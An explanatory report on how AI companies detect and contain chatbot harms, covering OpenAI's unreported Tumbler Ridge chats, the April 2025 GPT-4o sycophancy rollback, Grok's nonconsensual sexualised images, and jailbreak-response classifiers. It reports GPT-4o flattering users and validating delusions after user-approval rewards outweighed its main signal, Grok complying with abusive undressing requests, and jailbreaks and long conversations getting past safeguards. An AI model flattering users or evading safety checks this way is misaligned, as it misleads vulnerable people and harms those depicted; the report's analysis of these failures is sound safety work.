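In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI read the chats before the shooting. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (Fernholz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged the chats and that the company banned the account that month. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*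 (Christian) reports that employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it.

OpenAI had given the police information about another shooting only weeks earlier. In late April 2025 it learned of the attack at Florida State University, found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect, and shared what it had, according to a company statement quoted by Mother Jones (2026). That decision was easier than the one in June, when OpenAI had to decide whether to report someone for what she might do, because the attack had already happened and there was a suspect.

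On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13 at her former school, before killing herself. This account comes from a lawsuit by the province of British Columbia, described in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

News of the June discussions came out within two weeks of the attack. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's failure to report the user "very disturbing" and summoned its safety team to Ottawa on 24 February, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*. OpenAI has maintained that the case fell below its threshold for notifying the authorities. Altman later apologised publicly, and the company says it has strengthened its referral rules, according to the news aggregator Particle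 News. The April account of its procedure followed.

Particle News first counted seven lawsuits from victims' families, and by September more than 30 families and survivors had sued in a federal court in California. On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. The province wants compensation for its costs, which include replacing the school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK also reports that in June Florida became the first US state to sue the company. Florida's attorney general has opened a separate criminal investigation connected with the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

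### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI says the case fell short of its threshold, which fits reports that it reviewed the chats in June and chose not to call the police. The details of the internal debate are less certain because they come mainly from the Journal's reporting. British Columbia's lawsuit relies on that reporting as well as on whistleblowers, so where the two accounts agree, the lawsuit's claims may come from the Journal.

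Victims go further and allege that OpenAI "knew the Shooter was planning the attack". Employees could have found the chats frightening without knowing of any plan. This matters because OpenAI's policy depended on an imminent threat, and someone can describe gun violence at length without intending to commit it. The court may have to examine the chats and what staff wrote about them at the time.

British Columbia also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the account without permanently blocking the user, who then continued on another account. If so, the ban failed to cut off her access to ChatGPT. A ban can even make a dangerous user harder to follow, because a new account has no history for reviewers to check. OpenAI committed in April to look for banned users' other accounts, which would address this weakness if the detection works.

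The most serious allegation is that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. It comes from lawsuits covered in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), and OpenAI denies the claims. If the allegation is true, people responsible for the company's political relationships overruled staff who had assessed the danger. Commercial and political pressure on safety staff is a wider problem, but this allegation is specific enough for a court to test against internal messages and testimony.

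British Columbia says a warning could have prevented the attack. That depends on what the police would have done with it in June 2025. They might have visited the attacker, found grounds to act or arranged help. They might also have recorded the report and done nothing more, if the chats described violence but no crime. The families can reasonably say that OpenAI took away any chance of police intervention by not reporting the chats, but it's much harder to show that the police would likely have intervened.

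British Columbia and OpenAI also disagree about what the company has done since. OpenAI points to its continuing safety work and its cooperation with governments and police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company has taken no meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors, families and the community.

### When is a report to the police worth the risk?

A company that rarely calls the police will miss some attackers, but calling more readily will send officers to the homes of people who were never going to hurt anyone. A simple calculation shows why reasonable people choose different thresholds for calling.

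Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will carry out an attack, and *s* the chance that a police report would prevent it. Let *L* be the number of mistaken reports that would together do as much harm as one attack. On average, a report does more good than harm if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > 1 − *p*

This is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than 1 ÷ (*sL* + 1).

Suppose someone thinks an attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken reports and that the police would stop one attacker in five. That person should want a report whenever the risk of an attack is above about 1 in 2,000. Someone who equates an attack with 1,000 mistaken reports and expects the police to stop one attacker in twenty should set the threshold at about 1 in 50. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of 40 even though neither person is careless about human life.

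Even at the stricter threshold, the company would report about 50 harmless people for each attacker among the borderline cases. OpenAI's requirement of an "imminent and credible" risk probably means an even higher threshold. That would spare many harmless people a police visit, but it would also miss people whose intentions are real and hard to read.

The calculation leaves out effects on people the company never reports. It also treats every mistaken report as equally harmful, although some end in embarrassment and others in death. Much of the civil liberties case is based on these two omissions.

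### The civil liberties case

The August 2025 policy angered many people, and Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collects their objections. One was that armed police often lack training in calming people down and can make a mental health crisis worse. Earlier that year, police had killed a man in a psychotic crisis involving a chatbot. In cases like that, calling the police can cause a death that might otherwise not have happened.

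Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would find a user's precise location, and how it would guard against swatting, in which someone provokes an armed police raid on another person's home. An attacker could open an account in a victim's name, type threats into ChatGPT and wait for a reviewer to report them. The reviewer has only the text and the account details to judge by. Reporting threats more readily would make this kind of attack easier.

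Confidentiality is another concern. Altman had called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy people expect from "a therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and some lawyers use AI to sort through evidence. Lawyers can't safely use a system for this work if it might report what they type.

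Therapists' confidentiality has limits as well. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient is likely to attack. Altman's comparison therefore doesn't rule out every report. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, arrange another appointment or offer treatment. An OpenAI reviewer reads a stranger's transcript, which is a weaker basis for deciding that the person is dangerous.

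Some users may stop confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, but a frightened person may not know that, or may not trust the policy to last. OpenAI estimates that a million or more people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. If fear of being reported silenced 1% of them, at least 10,000 people a week would lose whatever encouragement it gives them to seek help. The number who stay silent is hard to measure because they leave no record. It is also hard to judge whether their silence does more harm than good, since ChatGPT's replies may help some of them and harm others.

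Critics also expect surveillance to spread. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, cited Edward Snowden's disclosures about large technology companies' cooperation with US government spying. Once a company has built a system to scan conversations and contact the police, a government can ask it to look for something else. OpenAI's policy partly supports this worry. Within eight months, the company had loosened its description of the evidence it needs, after an attack and under pressure from the Canadian government. It still refers users to the police only for threats against other people, which is far from the political surveillance McGuinness feared. But each new tragedy is likely to create pressure to report more, and people who were wrongly reported may have no comparable public voice.

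Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, blamed some of OpenAI's critics. He called the policy a predictable response to lawsuits and press campaigns that held the company responsible for the actions of unwell people. Others argued that OpenAI should fix or withdraw a harmful product before calling the police on its users. Their objection is strongest when the chatbot has encouraged a user's delusion, and weaker when someone who already plans to kill asks it for help.

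These objections apply at different stages. Automated scanning affects every user, and human review affects everyone whose conversation the software flags, including people who have done nothing wrong. By the time trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that someone may be in danger, much of the privacy loss has already happened. The main risks of calling the police at that point are that the encounter goes badly and that other users lose trust. The civil liberties case is therefore stronger against wide scanning and low thresholds than against a report that several trained reviewers have recommended after reading the conversation in context.

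### Who else can read the chats

Beyond safety review, conversations that a company keeps for one reason can later be sought as evidence in court. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million randomly selected ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI said it was removing identifying details and would press for strict limits on access. The Times' lawyers pointed out that another AI company had agreed to hand over 5 million private chats in a different case.

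OpenAI said in the same statement that it planned to introduce client-side encryption, which scrambles messages on the user's device so that the company can't read what it stores. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious risks, such as threats to life or plans to harm others, might reach a "small, highly vetted team". This would protect most users from human readers. But human reviewers are there partly to catch the software's mistakes, and that could be harder if they saw only what the software sent them. Giving them more context would make the system less private.

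In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that people were reading users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. The evidence included leaked internal documents and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors were reportedly involved (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The same article noted that Europe's top court had made the company that collects users' data responsible for informing them. Reading prompts to improve models is separate from safety review, but a user who learns that hundreds of people may read ordinary chats has less reason to believe that only a few vetted staff see the dangerous ones.

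Strict enforcement can also push people towards services with weaker protections. As the largest chatbot platforms tightened their rules, banned users moved to uncensored companion sites, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Solo developers run many of these sites, with weak age checks and light moderation. A user who leaves a large platform to escape its reviewers may gain no privacy, because the smaller sites' developers can read private chats.

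## What can a company change within hours or days?

Banning an account deals with one person. If a chatbot treats everyone badly, or thousands of people misuse the same feature, the company has to change the product. It can do that within days only if the change needs little or no new model training. Seven measures can be quick enough. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has already decided to act.

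| Measure | Time to take effect | Main side effects | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | May change replies on unrelated subjects | A fault of tone or manner that appears in most conversations |
| Roll back the model | About a day | Users lose the update's improvements and get the old version's faults back | A harm that arrived with a recent update |
| Tighten or train a classifier | Minutes to tighten, days to weeks to train | Blocks more harmless messages | Content that a reader could recognise on sight |
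| Remove a feature | Hours | Harmless users lose it too | A harm that depends on one function |
| Limit usage | Hours | Restricts heavy but harmless users | A harm that grows with volume or time spent |
| Ban accounts | Minutes per account | Punishes some people wrongly, and others return under new names | Deliberate abuse by a few people |
| Block a region | Hours to days | Leaves users elsewhere free to continue | Conduct that is illegal in some countries |

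Staff can rewrite a system prompt and see the effect almost at once. But the model keeps the tendencies it learned in training, and an instruction to stop flattering people may make the chatbot curt with someone who needs encouragement. Rolling back to an earlier version of the model also removes the bad training. This works only if the company has kept a version from before the harm began, and if the harm came from the model rather than from a new button or a new way of using the product.

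A company can make a classifier stricter within minutes by lowering the score that triggers an intervention. Training it to recognise something new takes longer.

Removing a feature is the surest of the seven, since nobody can misuse a function that no longer exists. It is least suitable when people depend on that function, as some Replika users did on their companions. Usage limits have the same drawback. The heaviest users in the OpenAI–MIT trial reported the most dependence, which is a reason to cap daily use, but a cap can cut off a lonely person who may have nobody else to talk to.

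A regional block depends on where the user is, which may not be where the victim is. If a company stops users in Britain from making sexualised images of real people, someone in another country can still make such an image of a woman in Britain.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and complaints for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted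 to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

OpenAI contained the problem within hours of recognising it and finished the rollback about two days later. But the faulty version was in use for up to five days on a service with about 500 million weekly users (OpenAI's figure, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). It reportedly praised one user for "speaking your truth" after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

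OpenAI was fast partly because users complained loudly and an earlier version was ready. Georgetown Law notes that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Staff could therefore also correct some of the fault by editing that message.

The deeper cause was in post-training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary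 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose that training combines two signals, with a weight *w* on user approval:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user approval

In an example with invented scores, someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

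| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Suppose that two engineers separately test changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight on approval. Both find that the honest reply still wins, but when the company combines their changes, the flattering reply wins.

OpenAI suspected an interaction of this kind, since each change had looked beneficial on its own. Unlike the example, the real update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who met in a war room on the Monday reached a simpler diagnosis, that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

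### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a chatbot that flatters well-meaning people would pass them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

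OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval, so judging it by user approval was likely to repeat the mistake made in training, and adding more testers would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

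The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that the new version felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the main problem was that OpenAI didn't heed staff who had noticed the sycophancy.

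Managers then had to choose between good figures and a few experts' unease. They released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The figures were probably easier to act on, because managers can compare a rise in daily use across versions, while a comment like "slightly off" gives them no clear threshold for stopping a launch.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

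These promises address the causes that OpenAI identified. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a commentary on OpenAI's explanation, compares it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. But a fix for an outage is easier to verify, because outsiders can see that the service works again. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The rollback was also limited, because the version that OpenAI restored was itself too flattering.

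### Grok's successive restrictions

A rollback is simplest when a harm arrives with one update, but Grok's ability to undress people in photographs developed over more than a year. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, describes the sequence. Grok could generate images on X from August 2024. In March 2025 xAI extended image generation to the @Grok account, which replies to people publicly, and about a month later the account could edit existing pictures. A new image model in July preserved real people's faces better. On 23–24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted.

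By then people could reach the image tools by addressing the @Grok account in a public thread, using the private chatbot inside X, or going to the separate Grok app and website. The "Edit Image" button led to the Grok website. Having several routes made containment harder, because restricting one left the others open.

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that the @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

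The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over a slightly longer period. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone could shift that estimate by about a fifth in either direction. The group didn't examine users' requests, so some of the 3 million images may have shown invented people (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Neither study could count how many people had consented, but even if only a small fraction of either total was made without consent, the number of victims would be very large.

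Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found that @Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that rate, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more images.

xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had begun investigating on 28 December. On the same day the @Grok account apologised for a sexualised image of two young girls. Measured from then, partial containment took 12 days and the fuller remedy took 17. The surge itself began three days after xAI started investigating.

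The companies' first announced measure was to punish users. On 3 January X said that it removed illegal material and suspended the accounts responsible, but it announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The companies later told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got round Grok's safeguards with innocent-sounding words, but *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research organisation AI Forensics, found that simple, direct requests were enough. Bans can work against a few determined people who get round safeguards, but if the safeguards blocked very little, the company had to change the tool.

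Changes to the tool followed in steps. The right-hand column below comes mainly from TechSpot (2026) and Conger and colleagues.

| Date in January 2026 | Restriction | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | Only paying subscribers could ask @Grok for images in public | Everything, for subscribers; for others, editing through X's website and app, and the separate Grok app |
| 14th | @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits; sexual content on the Grok app and website |
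| 14th | X blocked images of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where they are illegal | In Britain, some reworded requests, even from free accounts |

The first restriction was a usage limit, which took little engineering. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users carried on at the same rate, the limit would have cut public images by about 78%. But it did nothing for the victims of subscribers, and AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction" instead of removing the capability.

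The second restriction changed what @Grok would produce. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from 53% around the new year to under 10% on 13–14 January. X announced the restriction only on the 14th, so xAI had probably begun tightening its safeguards earlier. Subscribers may also have requested different kinds of pictures than free users did, which would account for some of the fall. Whatever the causes, public output changed substantially within about two weeks.

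Results were much worse in private. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and with 29 of 43 on 27–28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be chance. In 17 of the 45 cases where Grok complied in the first round, the reporters had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person.

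Reuters reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. So an effective block was technically possible, at least for openly abusive requests like these. The test doesn't show how the rivals would have handled users who hid their purpose.

xAI could have removed the editing of people's photographs on every route until better safeguards were ready. Harmless users would have lost a feature that the @Grok account had offered for less than a year. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending the tool in this way, but the companies refused and the commissioner had no power to compel them, according to FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

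By June the companies had added more safeguards, including sweeps to find and remove sexualised deepfakes. They had also promised quarterly reports and independent audits, according to the *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). But they hadn't shown that the safeguards worked. xAI told the Office that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its standalone app. That same month, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarises a Wired investigation. Regulators were still pursuing the case in December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, according to Vergnolle's *Grok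 is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Training a classifier from a few examples

After the January restrictions, @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards. A hurried filter often catches the cases that people have complained about but misses similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a company can avoid this problem with jailbreaks by blocking a whole family of attacks after seeing only one or a few succeed.

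The method has three steps. First, the company observes a jailbreak that worked. Next, in a step the researchers call jailbreak proliferation, a language model summarises the approach and writes many variations on it for different harmful requests. Finally, the company trains a classifier on the original, the variations and a collection of harmless messages. This classifier, or guard, checks each message before it reaches the main model and blocks those that resemble the attack. The harmless messages are essential because a guard trained only on attacks could score perfectly by blocking everything.

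To test this, the researchers took six known families of jailbreak and generated 1,000 variations of each. They used an existing guard, Llama Guard 2, to protect three models, including GPT-4o. They measured how many new attacks from the same families succeeded, and how many succeeded when the attacker changed the approach in a way the guard had not seen. They also checked how often the system refused ordinary questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

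The researchers compared five defences. The best was to retrain the guard itself. Retrained on one example from each family, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of modified attacks by 93.6%. Another defence, which used a language model to write text-matching rules, did well against similar attacks but considerably worse against modified ones, as one would expect of rules that depend on particular wording.

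When the researchers trained the guard on the original examples alone, 12% of all the test attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations. Generating more variations helped more consistently than using a more capable model to write them.

Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly. But the researchers trained the guard on harmless messages from WildChat and also measured refusals on WildChat, which they acknowledge probably lowered the measured refusal rate. On a real service, where people ask about things that no training set covers, the guard might block more harmless messages. The attackers in the test also couldn't study the new guard and adapt to it, as determined attackers would.

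A retrained guard helps only after somebody has noticed the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise harmful answers soon after sending them. They also warned that the method suits cases where a single failure does limited damage, because some attacks will succeed before the company responds.

### What Anthropic has deployed since

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that can stop a reply as Claude writes it. At first, they covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic listed forbidden uses, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses that come close to the forbidden ones, then had a model write examples of each. The borderline examples are meant to teach the classifiers to allow harmless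 questions, such as a biology student's.

When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic's staff rank it by severity and aim to strengthen the classifiers "within days to weeks". They can create training examples by generating variations of the jailbreak, a technique called proliferation. Generating a thousand variations should take far less than a few days, so most of the delay probably comes from confirming the problem, testing the new classifier and installing it everywhere Claude runs.

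Anthropic has several ways to find the first example. Slower monitoring software examines conversations after they happen. It can be more accurate than the live classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply, but it can't stop the conversation. Anthropic also uses it to estimate how often the live classifiers miss something or block a harmless message. Other examples come from Anthropic's bug bounty and from outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations, such as those doing legitimate research, from some of the blocking to limit its side effects.

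Anthropic had reason to think that responding within days could be fast enough. The experts it consulted said that a person trying to build such a weapon would mostly need help over a long period and many exchanges. One successful jailbreak would therefore not be enough if Anthropic closed the gap soon afterwards. This is plausible for weapons projects that take months, but it depends on the monitoring software or an outside tester finding the gap first.

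Some weaknesses require a change to the design of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws that government testers in the United States and Britain found in several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic quickly fixed some of them, but one jailbreak exposed a design problem, and the company chose to restructure the safeguards instead of blocking that single method. Training on more examples helps a classifier that misjudges the information it has, but it helps much less when the design keeps the classifier from getting the information it needs to recognize the harm.

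### Which harms suit a quick classifier

The method works best when people can agree on what to block. A trained reader can usually tell from a message and its reply whether someone is getting instructions for a weapon. The reader's judgment becomes the label for the first example and all its variations. Blocking is also the right response, since nobody outside a small group of vetted researchers needs the answer.

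Sexualised images of real people meet part of this description. Software can often recognise a request to remove someone's clothes from a photograph, but it can't determine whether that person agreed. A company can avoid that problem by refusing all such requests, as Grok's rivals did in the Reuters test, though this also blocks some people who want to edit pictures of themselves. One image can humiliate someone as soon as it is posted, and a filter trained a week later protects only people targeted after that. This harm therefore fails Peng and colleagues' condition that single failures should do little damage.

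Flattery is almost the reverse, because a single fawning reply rarely does much harm, which gives a company time to respond, but it is hard to label. The same reply, "This is a brilliant idea", may be a fair comment on one business plan and a dangerous thing to tell someone who plans to spend their savings on another. A classifier would have to judge the plan as well as the praise, and in a case like Allan Brooks's, a claimed discovery in mathematics. Generating 1,000 variations wouldn't solve this, because the model writing them would have to make the same judgment each time. If it got some wrong, the company would be training its classifier on mistakes.

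Emotional dependence is even harder to address, because the evidence may be spread over months of conversations that each look friendly and harmless. A company can train a classifier to recognise some signs, as OpenAI did for its study with MIT, but blocking the conversation could leave the user worse off. The chatbot has to reply differently, perhaps by being less intimate or by encouraging the person to see friends, and it needs further training to do that reliably across millions of conversations.

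## Why do some harms take months or years to fix?

OpenAI finished withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o on 29 April 2025, but ChatGPT kept flattering people. OpenAI had restored a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, and an update aimed specifically at users in distress followed on 3 October, more than five months after the rollback.

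OpenAI couldn't remove GG's flattery and keep its mathematical ability because a language model doesn't store them separately. Training adjusts the same billions of numbers to produce both, so returning to an earlier version discards all later training. OpenAI could still have gone back further and accepted a weaker model. Hundreds of millions of people would have received slightly worse answers, but a much smaller number, whom the company had not yet counted, would have been in less danger.

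### The repair after the rollback

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to its models. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

| Date | Step | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Rollback to GG | Removed the April update but left a milder version of the same fault |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model | ChatGPT validates users less and challenges delusional ideas more |
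| 3 October 2025 | Update to GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5 | ChatGPT recognises distress better, calms the conversation and suggests outside help |
| 27 October 2025 | New Model Spec | The written rules now cover delusions, mania and emotional reliance |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Paying users can no longer choose the old model |
| 14 May 2026 | Safety summaries | ChatGPT can take account of warning signs from earlier conversations |
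| 23 September 2026 | MentalHealthBench, a public test | Researchers can test replies to everyday mental health questions as well as emergencies |

Retraining accounts for part of the delay. For one update to GPT-4o, engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes before choosing one to release. But a company can retrain a model fairly quickly once it knows what behaviour it wants. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said it was working on an update for cases such as a user who says they can drive around the clock because they believe they are invincible after two sleepless nights. Before the update, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. OpenAI released the update 38 days later.

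OpenAI also lacked a way to measure the problem. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two tests built for the October update that didn't exist when the August model launched, one for emotional reliance and one for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. When OpenAI later ran the second test on the August model, using deliberately difficult cases, only 27% of the replies followed the company's rules. Without such a test, engineers comparing versions of a model can't tell which handles delusions best.

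OpenAI moved much faster when it already had a measure and didn't have to define a new kind of harm first. In June 2025, it began rolling back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing the update, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

While OpenAI prepared the October update, it used a form of containment that did not require retraining the model people were talking to. Software called a router sent the sensitive parts of a conversation to a reasoning model, which handled them better but took longer to answer. After the update, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 Instant handled them just as well, so the router could send people in distress to that model for a quicker reply.

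### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

The October update did not solve a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in August. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

OpenAI gave no technical explanation, but a likely one follows from how chatbots produce text. Each time the user writes, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model continues it. At the start, that text is little more than the system prompt and one message, so the habits learned in post-training largely determine the reply. After five hundred messages, the text is mostly conversation, including hundreds of the model's own warm and agreeable replies, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. Companies also probably train mostly on short exchanges,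 which cost less to write and grade. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so the software may eventually drop or shorten the oldest messages, including the one where the user first mentioned suicide.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose that each reply to a person in crisis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and that the replies are independent of one another. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in a conversation with *n* replies is:

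1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is about 2% for 20 replies and about 63% for 1,000. A failure rate that looks excellent in a test of single messages can therefore be too high for the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to depend on the chatbot.

Harms that develop over long conversations are slow to test for. A tester can judge a single reply in a minute, but a conversation of several hundred messages takes hours to write or simulate, and a simulated user may not behave like someone who is becoming unwell. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, praised the newer model's specific advice but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

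### How safety summaries work

Starting a new chat clears the accumulated text, but it can also remove the warning signs. For example, if someone writes on Monday that they want to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday asks in a new chat what time an office building closes, the question looks harmless on its own.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was researching ways to make ChatGPT respond safely across several conversations. Almost nine months later, it described a method in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It works roughly as follows:

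1. A conversation contains signs of suicidal intent, self-harm or a wish to harm others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when such signs justify keeping a note.
2. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note of what was said that matters for safety.
3. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time. The note is not meant to personalise ChatGPT's ordinary replies.
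4. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT uses it as context.
5. ChatGPT can then try to calm the person, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI trained it to use the notes in this way.

In the example, a note from Monday could lead ChatGPT to treat Thursday's question more cautiously. OpenAI also trained the model to connect warning signs within one long conversation, which doesn't require a note.

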